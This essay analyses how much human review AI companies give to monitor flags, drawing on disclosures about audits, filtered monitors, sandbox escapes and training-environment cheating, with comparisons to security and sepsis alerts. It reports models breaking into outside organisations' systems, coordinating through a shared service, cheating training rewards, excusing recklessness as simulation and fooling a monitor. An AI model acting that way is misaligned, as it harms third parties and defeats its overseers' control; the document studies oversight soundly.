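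Planting known problems gives a clearer measure. When Anthropic instructed ten models to behave oddly in specific ways, its automated audit identified the behaviour in seven, with no human involved. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to undermine the company and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a model trained to insert flaws into code only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce, although Anthropic's separate monitoring system detected the behaviour.

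More reviewers would not have helped with that model, because the audit produced nothing for them to review. Something similar happened with a real release, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's pre-release tests never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic later found that the model behaved badly in such an exercise.

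The audit scores contained a faint warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Running more scenarios would have shown more clearly whether the gap was real. This would have taken computing time but very little human reading, so more automated testing might have been useful here even without extra reviewers.

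### One transcript for every 500 flags

Anthropic monitors its own employees' use of the coding agent Claude Code, and its February report gives the clearest figures on how many flags people read. A supervising model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms and summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

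That is almost as many flags as in the earlier example with a million transcripts, where reading them all at 30 minutes each would have needed 126 full-time reviewers. At that rate, reading 20 transcripts takes ten hours. The comparison is slightly unfair because one transcript can contain several flags and the summaries cover more than the 20, but people still read closely only a tiny part of what the supervisor flagged. Neither the supervisor nor the employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the catastrophes Anthropic was looking for, so nearly all of those flags were probably false alarms or minor problems.

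By April, Anthropic was running two kinds of monitor over more of its internal traffic, and each flagged about 1% of what it checked. A filter discarded 95% of the flags from the more thorough monitor, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps on a task) a week. They were still reading about 50 in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second report. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. If researchers keep reading 50 a week, they will be less likely to see any given flag.

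The main concern is what the filter discards. Anthropic tested this by hiding five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the filter let four through. With only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that it lets through could plausibly be anywhere from under a third to nearly all. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how the changes affect misses.

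Two real incidents suggest a weakness. In each, the model Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the pipeline never brought them to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrates on the routes to catastrophe, and says it would have liked to see the incidents anyway. The bottleneck argument implies losses like these, in which no one reviews a correct flag.

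People also check the agents' work as it happens, but only lightly. Claude Code shows users many commands for approval before running them. Anthropic judged this check weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because users rarely find anything malicious and so are not very cautious. Most of these users let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking, even though they are Anthropic's own staff and know better than most people what the agents can do wrong.

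### A thousand alerts in five months

In March 2026 OpenAI published the first results from its monitoring of staff coding sessions. IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these conversations came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims.

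A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 trajectories that people read at Anthropic. This may be a coincidence, or both companies may have adjusted their systems until a small team could keep up. However, they reached their numbers differently, Anthropic by ranking flags and OpenAI by counting those above a severity level.

OpenAI's low count could mean that the monitor filters well, that it raises an alert only for extreme cases, or that the problems are rare. The table shows three invented situations, each with 1,000 alerts from 20 million trajectories.

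| Situation | Real failures | Real failures among the alerts | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| High threshold | 20,000 | 800 | 200 | 19,200 |
| Rare problems | 50 | 45 | 955 | 5 |

Reviewers could tell whether problems are rare from the share of alerts they confirm, since only 4.5% of alerts are real when problems are rare and at least 80% are real in the other situations. They could not use that share to tell a good filter from a high threshold, because the two differ only in the failures that the monitor did not report. Finding those failures would require reading trajectories that raised no alert. A random sample of 3,000 of these would contain about three missed failures with the high threshold and probably none with the good filter. At 30 minutes each, reading the sample would take 1,500 hours. Reviewers would probably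 find missed failures much sooner by reading the cases that scored just below the threshold.

OpenAI can check the monitor without any additional reading by using its own red-teaming. It knows how many test attacks its staff made, so it can calculate the share that raised an alert. This measures recall only for the kinds of attack that people thought of.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, as well as others they had not reported. How strong this evidence is depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 30 interactions, OpenAI could be fairly confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in ten problems of the kind employees notice. That estimate would not cover coherent scheming, since a scheming model would presumably try not to be noticed. A count of zero at the highest level could mean that there was no scheming or that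 the monitor cannot recognise it.

The count also covers only coding sessions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Failures that are very rare across all traffic can be common in particular conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times in late July with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of those runs, or 8%.

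### Searching 481 million transcripts

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Before releasing a model, the company gives it hacking exercises in a sealed environment, where it must retrieve hidden information from a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

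Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

This search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems.

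Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its red team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records of training. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them.

| Stage | Transcripts or runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| July search: runs reviewed | 141,006 | |
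| Runs involved in the three incidents | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Wider search: transcripts scanned for signs of internet access | 481 million | |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Runs involved in the four incidents | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

Anthropic's summary gives the 9.2 million transcripts and the four incidents, but not the number of transcripts that Claude passed on to people. Reading all 9.2 million would have taken one person working full time 2,300 years at 30 minutes each, or 77 years at one minute each. Without a model to do most of the reading, Anthropic would have had to search far fewer transcripts or use a much cruder filter.

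The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The search was also designed to find internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

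The Next Web's article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that laws on reporting AI incidents apply only once a company knows about one, and it calls Anthropic's post "a detailed account of how expensive knowing is". The effort required depended largely on how much Anthropic already knew. Once it had learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for and where, it found three of the four incidents in a day.

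### Failures without flags, and flags without a follow-up

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures describe several problems that it should have dealt with sooner. A monitor had flagged some of them at the time, but not others.

| Problem | Did a monitor flag it? | Why it went unaddressed |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during evaluations, from April onwards | None reported | Nobody had searched the transcripts |
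| The break-in of January | None reported | Nobody had searched, and the July search missed it |
| An agent deleted many cluster jobs during an employee's unlogged session | No | Monitoring did not cover the session |
| Safety filters were off for contractors for eleven months | No | The same setting stopped the recording of flags |
| Mythos Preview deleted cluster jobs in two incidents | Yes | The filter did not pass the flags on |
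| Flawed training exercises stayed in use | Yes, in some cases | Reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms |

The break-ins belong in the first group because Anthropic monitored evaluations much less than it monitored its staff. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It had already written in April that its main monitoring did not cover most evaluations. It could search the records later because it had kept them.

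Sampling might have caught some of these runs. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that its monitor sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor checks about two exchanges in a run of 1,000. Anthropic later tested the monitor on the transcripts and found that it flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, which gives a 1,000-exchange run a 63% chance of raising at least one flag. For Mythos 5, the chance falls to 2%, because the monitor accepted the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated and flagged only about 1% of its actions. Checking every exchange in a Mythos 5 run of that length would have raised about ten flags, which would then have had to get past the filter.

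The filters that stop customers from using Anthropic's models for hacking would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts from July. Anthropic does not use these filters in hacking exercises because they raise too many flags there. Security teams have the same trouble with correct alerts about expected behaviour. When an exercise consists of attacks, an attack detector's alerts are almost always correct but give the reviewer almost no information. The reviewer needs to know whether the target is real, and Anthropic has since built a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment.

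The contractors' case involved no known harm. For eleven months, about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, in about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a newer model to scan the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate testing, the scan flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. One person could read these in less than a week, so the result was easy to check once someone noticed the gap. Before that, as with the deleted cluster jobs, more review time would not have helped because reviewers had no flags to read.

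The conclusion of the bottleneck argument is wrong for this group of problems, because flagging where there had been none would have given people a chance to catch serious failures sooner. But the disclosures probably make this group look larger than it is. People find unmonitored failures through the damage they cause or in later searches, but may never notice a real failure whose flag was discarded.

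The training exercises are the best direct evidence for the premise about speed. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks in artificial environments. Some environments have flaws that let a model get the reward by cheating, and this can teach it to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic writes that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

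Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and allowed them back only after repairs. The company could do this because, unlike curl, it controlled the source of the flags.

Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The mistakes happened while the system was under strain, which fits the claim that surplus flags make reviewers worse. But Anthropic has not published a comparison of busy and quiet periods, and its remedy suggests that it blames unclear rules at least as much as overwork.

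Flagged environments are easier to manage than flagged transcripts in one respect, because each environment produces many training episodes and a single repair can remove many flags. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes came from a small set of tasks, some of which had no working solution. A reviewer can see that such a task is broken without reading every episode.

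### How long a serious finding takes to judge

Anthropic's descriptions of its monitoring give the number of items in Naito's inequality, but not how many researchers share the reading, how long each trajectory takes to read, how long flags wait or what proportion of them prove real. Reading the 50 trajectories each week would take about eight hours in total at ten minutes each, but would need almost four full-time people at three hours each. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether reviewers are struggling to keep up or have time to spare.

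OpenAI has said that its monitor sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. That figure measures how quickly the monitor escalates a case, but oversight depends on how soon a person reaches a decision. The curl and OpenSSL projects have disclosed more about their review queues than the AI companies have.

The cost estimates assume 30 minutes of review per flag, which is probably too short for agents. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A summary can direct a reviewer to the important hour, but only if the model that wrote it identified that hour correctly.

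The incidents also show that finding a failure can be much quicker than understanding it. On 30 July, a week after the search began, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, questioned the models about what they had done, and examined their internal activity, and they concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

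The initial judgement took a few days and got an important part of the answer wrong. The revised one took about six weeks longer and covered only three of the four incidents in depth. METR's independent investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which can be extended. Experts can spend weeks on each incident when there are only four. If the wider search had found forty, Anthropic would have had to choose which to investigate properly, or settle for quick judgements like the one it made in July.

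A company can increase capacity quickly by reassigning staff. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and halted most new product features in the meantime. These engineers were strengthening systems, not reading transcripts, but the decision shows that the number of people available depends partly on a company's priorities.

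Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees may produce the first detailed outside account of how the company handled its own evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared.

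## From judging a flag to acting on it

Anthropic's filter kept two correct flags about deleted cluster jobs from the company's researchers, and its reviewers dismissed other correct flags about training exercises. Both mistakes left real problems in place, but they need different remedies. A correct flag can fail simply for lack of attention, when nobody reads it, but it can also fail because a reader misjudges it or because someone judges it correctly but lacks the authority or means to act.

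A simple product shows why the difference matters:

share of flagged failures dealt with = share read × share of those judged correctly × share of those acted on in time

If staff open 95% of the severe alerts they receive, judge 60% of the real ones correctly and act in time on half of those, they deal with about 29% of the flagged failures. Hiring enough people to open every alert would raise that to 30%, while judging 90% correctly would raise it to 43%. Extra staff may also improve judgement, since people in a hurry make more mistakes, but a company would need to know that hurry was causing the errors.

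### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had confined the models to sandboxes (sealed-off computers) but let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. The models used Artifactory as a message board and later to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report from that August describes the warnings its staff received, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a shorter account.

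| Date | What people or tools noticed | Who judged it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some unauthorised internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a scan for open connections on many machines | Responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
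| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had knocked out Artifactory | Incident responders, who found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Responders, who linked it to Hugging Face the next day | They began stopping ExploitGym runs |

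The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the port-sweep alert. People had looked into every warning in the table, so a lack of reviewers does not explain why the evaluation kept running.

The responders on 27 June correctly saw that the evaluation's agents were using Artifactory both to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. OpenAI does not explain their advice. They probably took the port sweep for a benign positive, since agents in a hacking test scan for weaknesses as part of the exercise. But OpenAI had intended the agents to stay in their sandboxes, and using a shared service to get beyond them was not part of the test.

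The responders on 5 July recognised a serious compromise and closed the routes they found, but agents had internet access again by 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew this, and some of the on-call responders knew about the message board by the end of June, but the people deciding what to repair in July did not have all of this information. A shared record of earlier alerts about Artifactory might have fixed that, but having more reviewers judge each alert separately would not have.

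Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the alerts as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Both judgements rely on hindsight. OpenAI's account describes the alerts that turned out to matter but not how many similar ones responders correctly closed in the same weeks. If responders had investigated 50 port sweeps and only this one was dangerous, the advice of 27 June would seem a much more understandable error, though it would have done the same damage.

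It is also unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run themselves. OpenAI now plans to define who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

OpenAI's means of stopping the work were certainly inadequate. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the whole evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. By then nobody doubted that the flags were real, and the company's leadership was following the response. Finding everything that had to stop still took ten days, whereas the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of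 several clusters. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by task, agent or type of work.

### The Target breach

The retailer Target had a similar failure in 2013, when thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the events from press reports and expert analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation. On 30 November the attackers installed software to send the stolen data out of the network, and Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts. The data began to leave on 2 December, and around midnight that night the attackers updated their software, which set off more alerts. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them.

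The alerts contained enough information to act on. FireEye's system had identified the outside servers that would receive the data, so staff could have blocked those addresses. Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) quotes a press investigation that found the first alerts came before any card data had left and should have been "impossible to miss".

The public record does not show whether Target's staff overlooked the alerts or read and misjudged them. The Senate staff suggest that the team may have taken them for false positives if the system raised alerts often. They also note that the main alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which would have given a busy analyst little reason to open it before the others. Target's antivirus software had detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Alerts from two products about the same server within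 days are stronger evidence than either alone, but, as at OpenAI, someone had to connect them.

FireEye's system could also delete malicious software automatically, but Target's team had left that feature off. The Senate staff do not explain why. Automatic deletion sometimes removes a legitimate program, which could stop sales during a retailer's busiest weeks. With the feature off, Target avoided that risk but depended on a person reacting within two days.

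### Flags that Anthropic did not record

For eleven months, a setting that turned off the biology filters for Anthropic's contractors also turned off logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", as The Next Web quotes Anthropic, so it could later be found only by searching the raw transcripts.

Reviewers would probably have had time for these flags. Anthropic's later scan flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 25 a week, which is half the number of agent trajectories that the company's researchers were already reading each week. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The original filters might have produced more flags than the newer model did, so the weekly figure is only a rough guide to the workload.

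Unrecorded flags are harder to notice than an overloaded queue, because an empty queue can also mean that nothing needed flagging. With little effort, a company can send a message that should trigger the filter through each of its platforms and confirm that a flag reaches a reviewer. Anthropic thinks that finding one such gap makes it more likely that others exist.

On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks until someone outside the company tipped Anthropic off in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. Its staff had the authority and means to act but had lacked the information.

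### What a prompt response is worth

These incidents show that neglecting a flag can lead to serious harm, but a handful of disasters can't show how much a prompt response usually helps. Medicine has better data. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly damage the organs. It is treatable with antibiotics, but delay is dangerous. Johns Hopkins developed an early-warning system called TREWS that alerts clinicians to possible cases. A clinician who opens the alert records whether they suspect an infection.

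A study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in five hospitals followed 6,877 patients who had set off an alert, turned out to have sepsis and received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients but not for the other 2,657. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (margin of error 1.7 to 5.1) in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. If the delay caused the whole difference, prompt confirmation would have prevented about 88 deaths among the 2,657.

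Prompt responses may not have caused the whole difference, because patients were not randomly assigned to them. Clinicians probably confirm obvious cases faster, and patients with obvious sepsis may differ from the others in ways that the adjustment missed. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts quickly may also give better care in general.

The comparison group also combines patients whose alerts nobody opened in time with patients whose alerts a clinician opened and wrongly dismissed, so the study cannot show how much of the possible benefit would come from more attention and how much from better judgement. The study counted only patients who had sepsis, so it does not estimate how much time false alerts took from other patients.

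A randomised trial in Thailand assigned patients to groups by chance, so its comparison doesn't depend on which alerts staff answered quickly. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60% under standard care. Alerts can therefore speed up treatment, although the trial took place in one hospital and the gain of about eight points is modest.

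The benefit also depends on staff believing the alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system, did badly in an external test of 38,455 hospital stays, where only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The paper attributes this low rate to alert fatigue and workload as well as to the model. It also credits the better results of TREWS partly to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design that system.

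### Thirty minutes to show that a flag is false

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed what happens when staff are unsure about an alert. Under the rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

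The rule covers only the most severe alerts. The monitoring behind it is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all use of the newer Astra model with tools. OpenAI has a separate target of 30 minutes for issuing the alert after the system surfaces the activity, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag, but OpenAI's own wording leaves the pause to people. In late August the company was still building software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

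The new rule mainly changes who bears the consequences of uncertainty. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous, and Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision, bore much of the resulting harm. Under the new rule, a run pauses when its safety is in doubt, so the delay falls on OpenAI's researchers. This corrects an imbalance, since a company that bears all the losses from a pause but only part of the harm from continuing will tend to pause too seldom. The rule also protects the engineer on call, who can stop an expensive run without having to prove that it was dangerous, since a colleague who wants it to continue must show that it is safe.

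The cost rule for setting alert thresholds shows when such a strict default makes sense, if a needless pause counts as a false alarm and a break-in as a miss. When a break-in would be a thousand times as bad as a needless pause, staff should pause unless the chance that the flag is real is below about 0.1%. Few reviewers could become that sure in half an hour, so pausing whenever doubt remains is close to the best policy. If the flagged activity is a huge training run and a pause would be a tenth as bad as the harm it could prevent, the threshold rises to about 9%, and OpenAI's default would stop a lot of work that should continue.

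Half an hour is a short time to show that a flag is false. Ellis estimated that ruling out one plausible but false vulnerability report takes an hour, and OpenSSL's staff find it harder to show that a flaw cannot be exploited than to show that it can. OpenAI has given its staff the harder task of ruling a problem out, so they will sometimes pause for false flags because they run out of time. However, they do not have to understand what happened before they act. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first account of its own break-ins, but a responder on the first day could have seen that nobody could rule out a real attack.

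### When most severe flags are false

A rule like this depends on severe flags being rare. Suppose a company has two real emergencies a week, its monitor pages staff for both, and staff clear 60% of the false pages within 30 minutes. Each pause lasts six hours on average.

| Pages a week | Real | False pages cleared in time | Pauses | Hours of paused work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
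| 40 | 2 | 23 | 17 | 102 |
| 400 | 2 | 239 | 161 | 966 |

Staff stop the same two emergencies in every row. At 40 pages a week, the company can tolerate the pauses if they affect separate small evaluations, but if they all affect one large training run, that run would be paused for 61% of the week. At 400 pages, each person answering them would need up to 200 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week.

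Long before that point, people would change how they apply the rule while its wording stayed the same. They could reserve the top severity level for fewer cases, which would miss some real ones. They could accept weaker evidence as conclusive, much as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on training exercises while the system was under strain. Or they could switch the mechanism off, as staff on some hospital wards did with their alarms. To detect such changes, a company could record the share of pages that staff clear within 30 minutes and have someone else re-examine a sample of the cleared pages later. If the share rose from 60% to 95% and the monitor had not changed, staff would probably be accepting weaker evidence.

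A company can tolerate more false flags when each pause disrupts less work. OpenAI's planned tools would help if they let responders stop one evaluation while the others keep running. Training runs can return to an earlier saved state. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was learning to cheat. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI's rule in handling attempts to escape a test environment. A classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, so if the reviewer is slow, the company loses one task and nobody is exposed to an attack.

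OpenAI uses the same order on a smaller scale in its products. In July 2026 it described a monitor for long coding sessions that can pause the session and ask the user to look more closely. The user has to wait and would usually suffer most of the damage too, so it is reasonable to let them decide, provided they read the message. Some customers who build their own software on OpenAI's models have less protection. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that for certain kinds of request the system can send the customer an alert but does not stop the conversation automatically. Unless the customer has built a way to stop the agent and put someone in charge of using it, even a correct alert will not stop the agent.

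### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. A port sweep in a hacking test may not count as a likely violation of a critical boundary, and a responder could have closed the alert as false because the activity came from a known evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this behaviour, and a security tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the breach. The page would have helped only if the recipients treated an agent outside its sandbox as a reason to stop, whatever test it was running.

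The restart on 7 July was at least as important. By then OpenAI had taken Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and reported a vulnerability to its developer, which is much of what a pause is for. Responders let the evaluations resume after closing the routes they knew about, without asking why agents in separate tests were working together. The published rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a flagged run to continue, but does not say what evidence staff need to restart one. OpenAI plans to name who approves restoration, but the approver will still need a standard to apply.

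Outsiders could not force either decision because they did not know about the alerts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

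## Ordering and thinning the queue

OpenAI's rule sends its most severe alerts straight to a person. Less severe flags go into a queue, and when there are more of them than people can read, someone has to decide which to read first or reduce the number that arrive. Security teams have long used fixed rules and scores to do both, and researchers have measured some of the review work these methods save and some of what they miss.

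### Severity and the chance of an attack

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. According to Sophos, a security company, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. A simple policy is to fix everything scored 7 or higher. This requires no data about attackers, but it still leaves about half of all scored vulnerabilities on the list.

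The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its creators limited the first version to 16 variables so it would run in a spreadsheet. Later versions apply machine learning to more than a thousand variables. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the two scores on about 239,000 published vulnerabilities, using the attacks that sensors recorded over the following 30 days.

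| Policy | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of those fixes that attackers were exploiting | Share of exploited vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the highest EPSS scores, with the threshold set to catch about as many | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

The first policy requires about 121,000 fixes and the second about 14,000. Each misses a quarter of the exploited vulnerabilities, or more than 2,000.

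One of the creators of EPSS wrote the comparison, and his company sells support for EPSS. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) reported a similar earlier result, that 5–7% of flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or higher were exploited, but it also introduced EPSS, so it is not independent confirmation. "Exploited" also means that somebody's sensors recorded an attack, so a quiet attack on a few targets may not count. A newly reported flaw will probably get a less reliable estimate too, because nobody has yet written about it or published code that exploits it.

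The chance that a flaw will be attacked somewhere in the world also differs from the harm an attack would do to a particular organisation. A hospital might reasonably fix a rarely attacked flaw in its patient records system before a frequently attacked one that slows its public website. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends combining exploitation data with information about which systems are exposed and how much an attack would harm the business.

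A fixed threshold also changes meaning when the model changes. EPSS version 4 added thousands of vulnerabilities used in ransomware and other malware, and Empirical Security's *EPSS* warns that scores moved as a result. A company that keeps its old threshold after such an update may have a different amount of work and miss different vulnerabilities.

A more basic weakness of severity scores is that people disagree about them. For the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), inspectors drew 72 vulnerabilities at random and had two cybersecurity specialists score each one separately. The specialists could analyse 69, and they gave identical ratings on every component of the score for only eight. Exact agreement is a strict test, because two people can differ on one component and still reach similar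 totals. Even so, the result gives a team little reason to rely on the difference between a 7.1 and a 7.4. The inspectors also tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent.

AI developers cannot yet build a good equivalent of EPSS for their own flags. EPSS learns from about 12,000 vulnerabilities that attackers exploit each month, while an AI company may confirm only a handful of serious failures in a year. The company therefore has to estimate the chance that a flag is real from a judge's score or from how often reviewers have confirmed similar flags.

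### What an hour of review is worth

A team can combine probability and severity in one score, and also account for how long each flag takes to judge:

score = probability that the flag is real × harm if it is real ÷ review time

The score is the harm reviewers can expect to uncover per hour. Reading flags from the highest score down makes the best use of a fixed number of hours, provided the estimates are right. Suppose the company with the coding assistant has 40 hours of review time this week and 310 flags, which would take 90 hours to read. It measures harm in points on a scale it made up.

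| Kind of flag | Number | Chance that it is real | Harm if real | Hours to review one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password exposed in a log | 40 | 10% | 40 | 0.5 | 8 |
| User's files deleted | 60 | 30% | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Insulting reply | 200 | 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Agents passing messages through a shared service | 10 | 2% | 100 | 2 | 1 |

If the reviewers read flags in order of score, they get through all the password flags and 40 of the 60 deletions, and can expect to uncover 280 points of harm. Reading in random order would uncover about 204. If they ranked by harm alone, they would spend half the week on the agents' messages and uncover only 180, less than with no ranking.

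But under this ranking, nobody ever reads the flags about agents' messages. The 2% is a guess, because the company has never investigated such a flag. If 30% of these flags are real, the true score is 15, the highest in the table, and 20 hours of reading would uncover 300 points, more than the whole week's work does now. The company would not find this out, because it updates its estimates only from flags that someone has read. OpenAI's staff did read warnings about such messages before the Hugging Face break-in, but they underestimated them.

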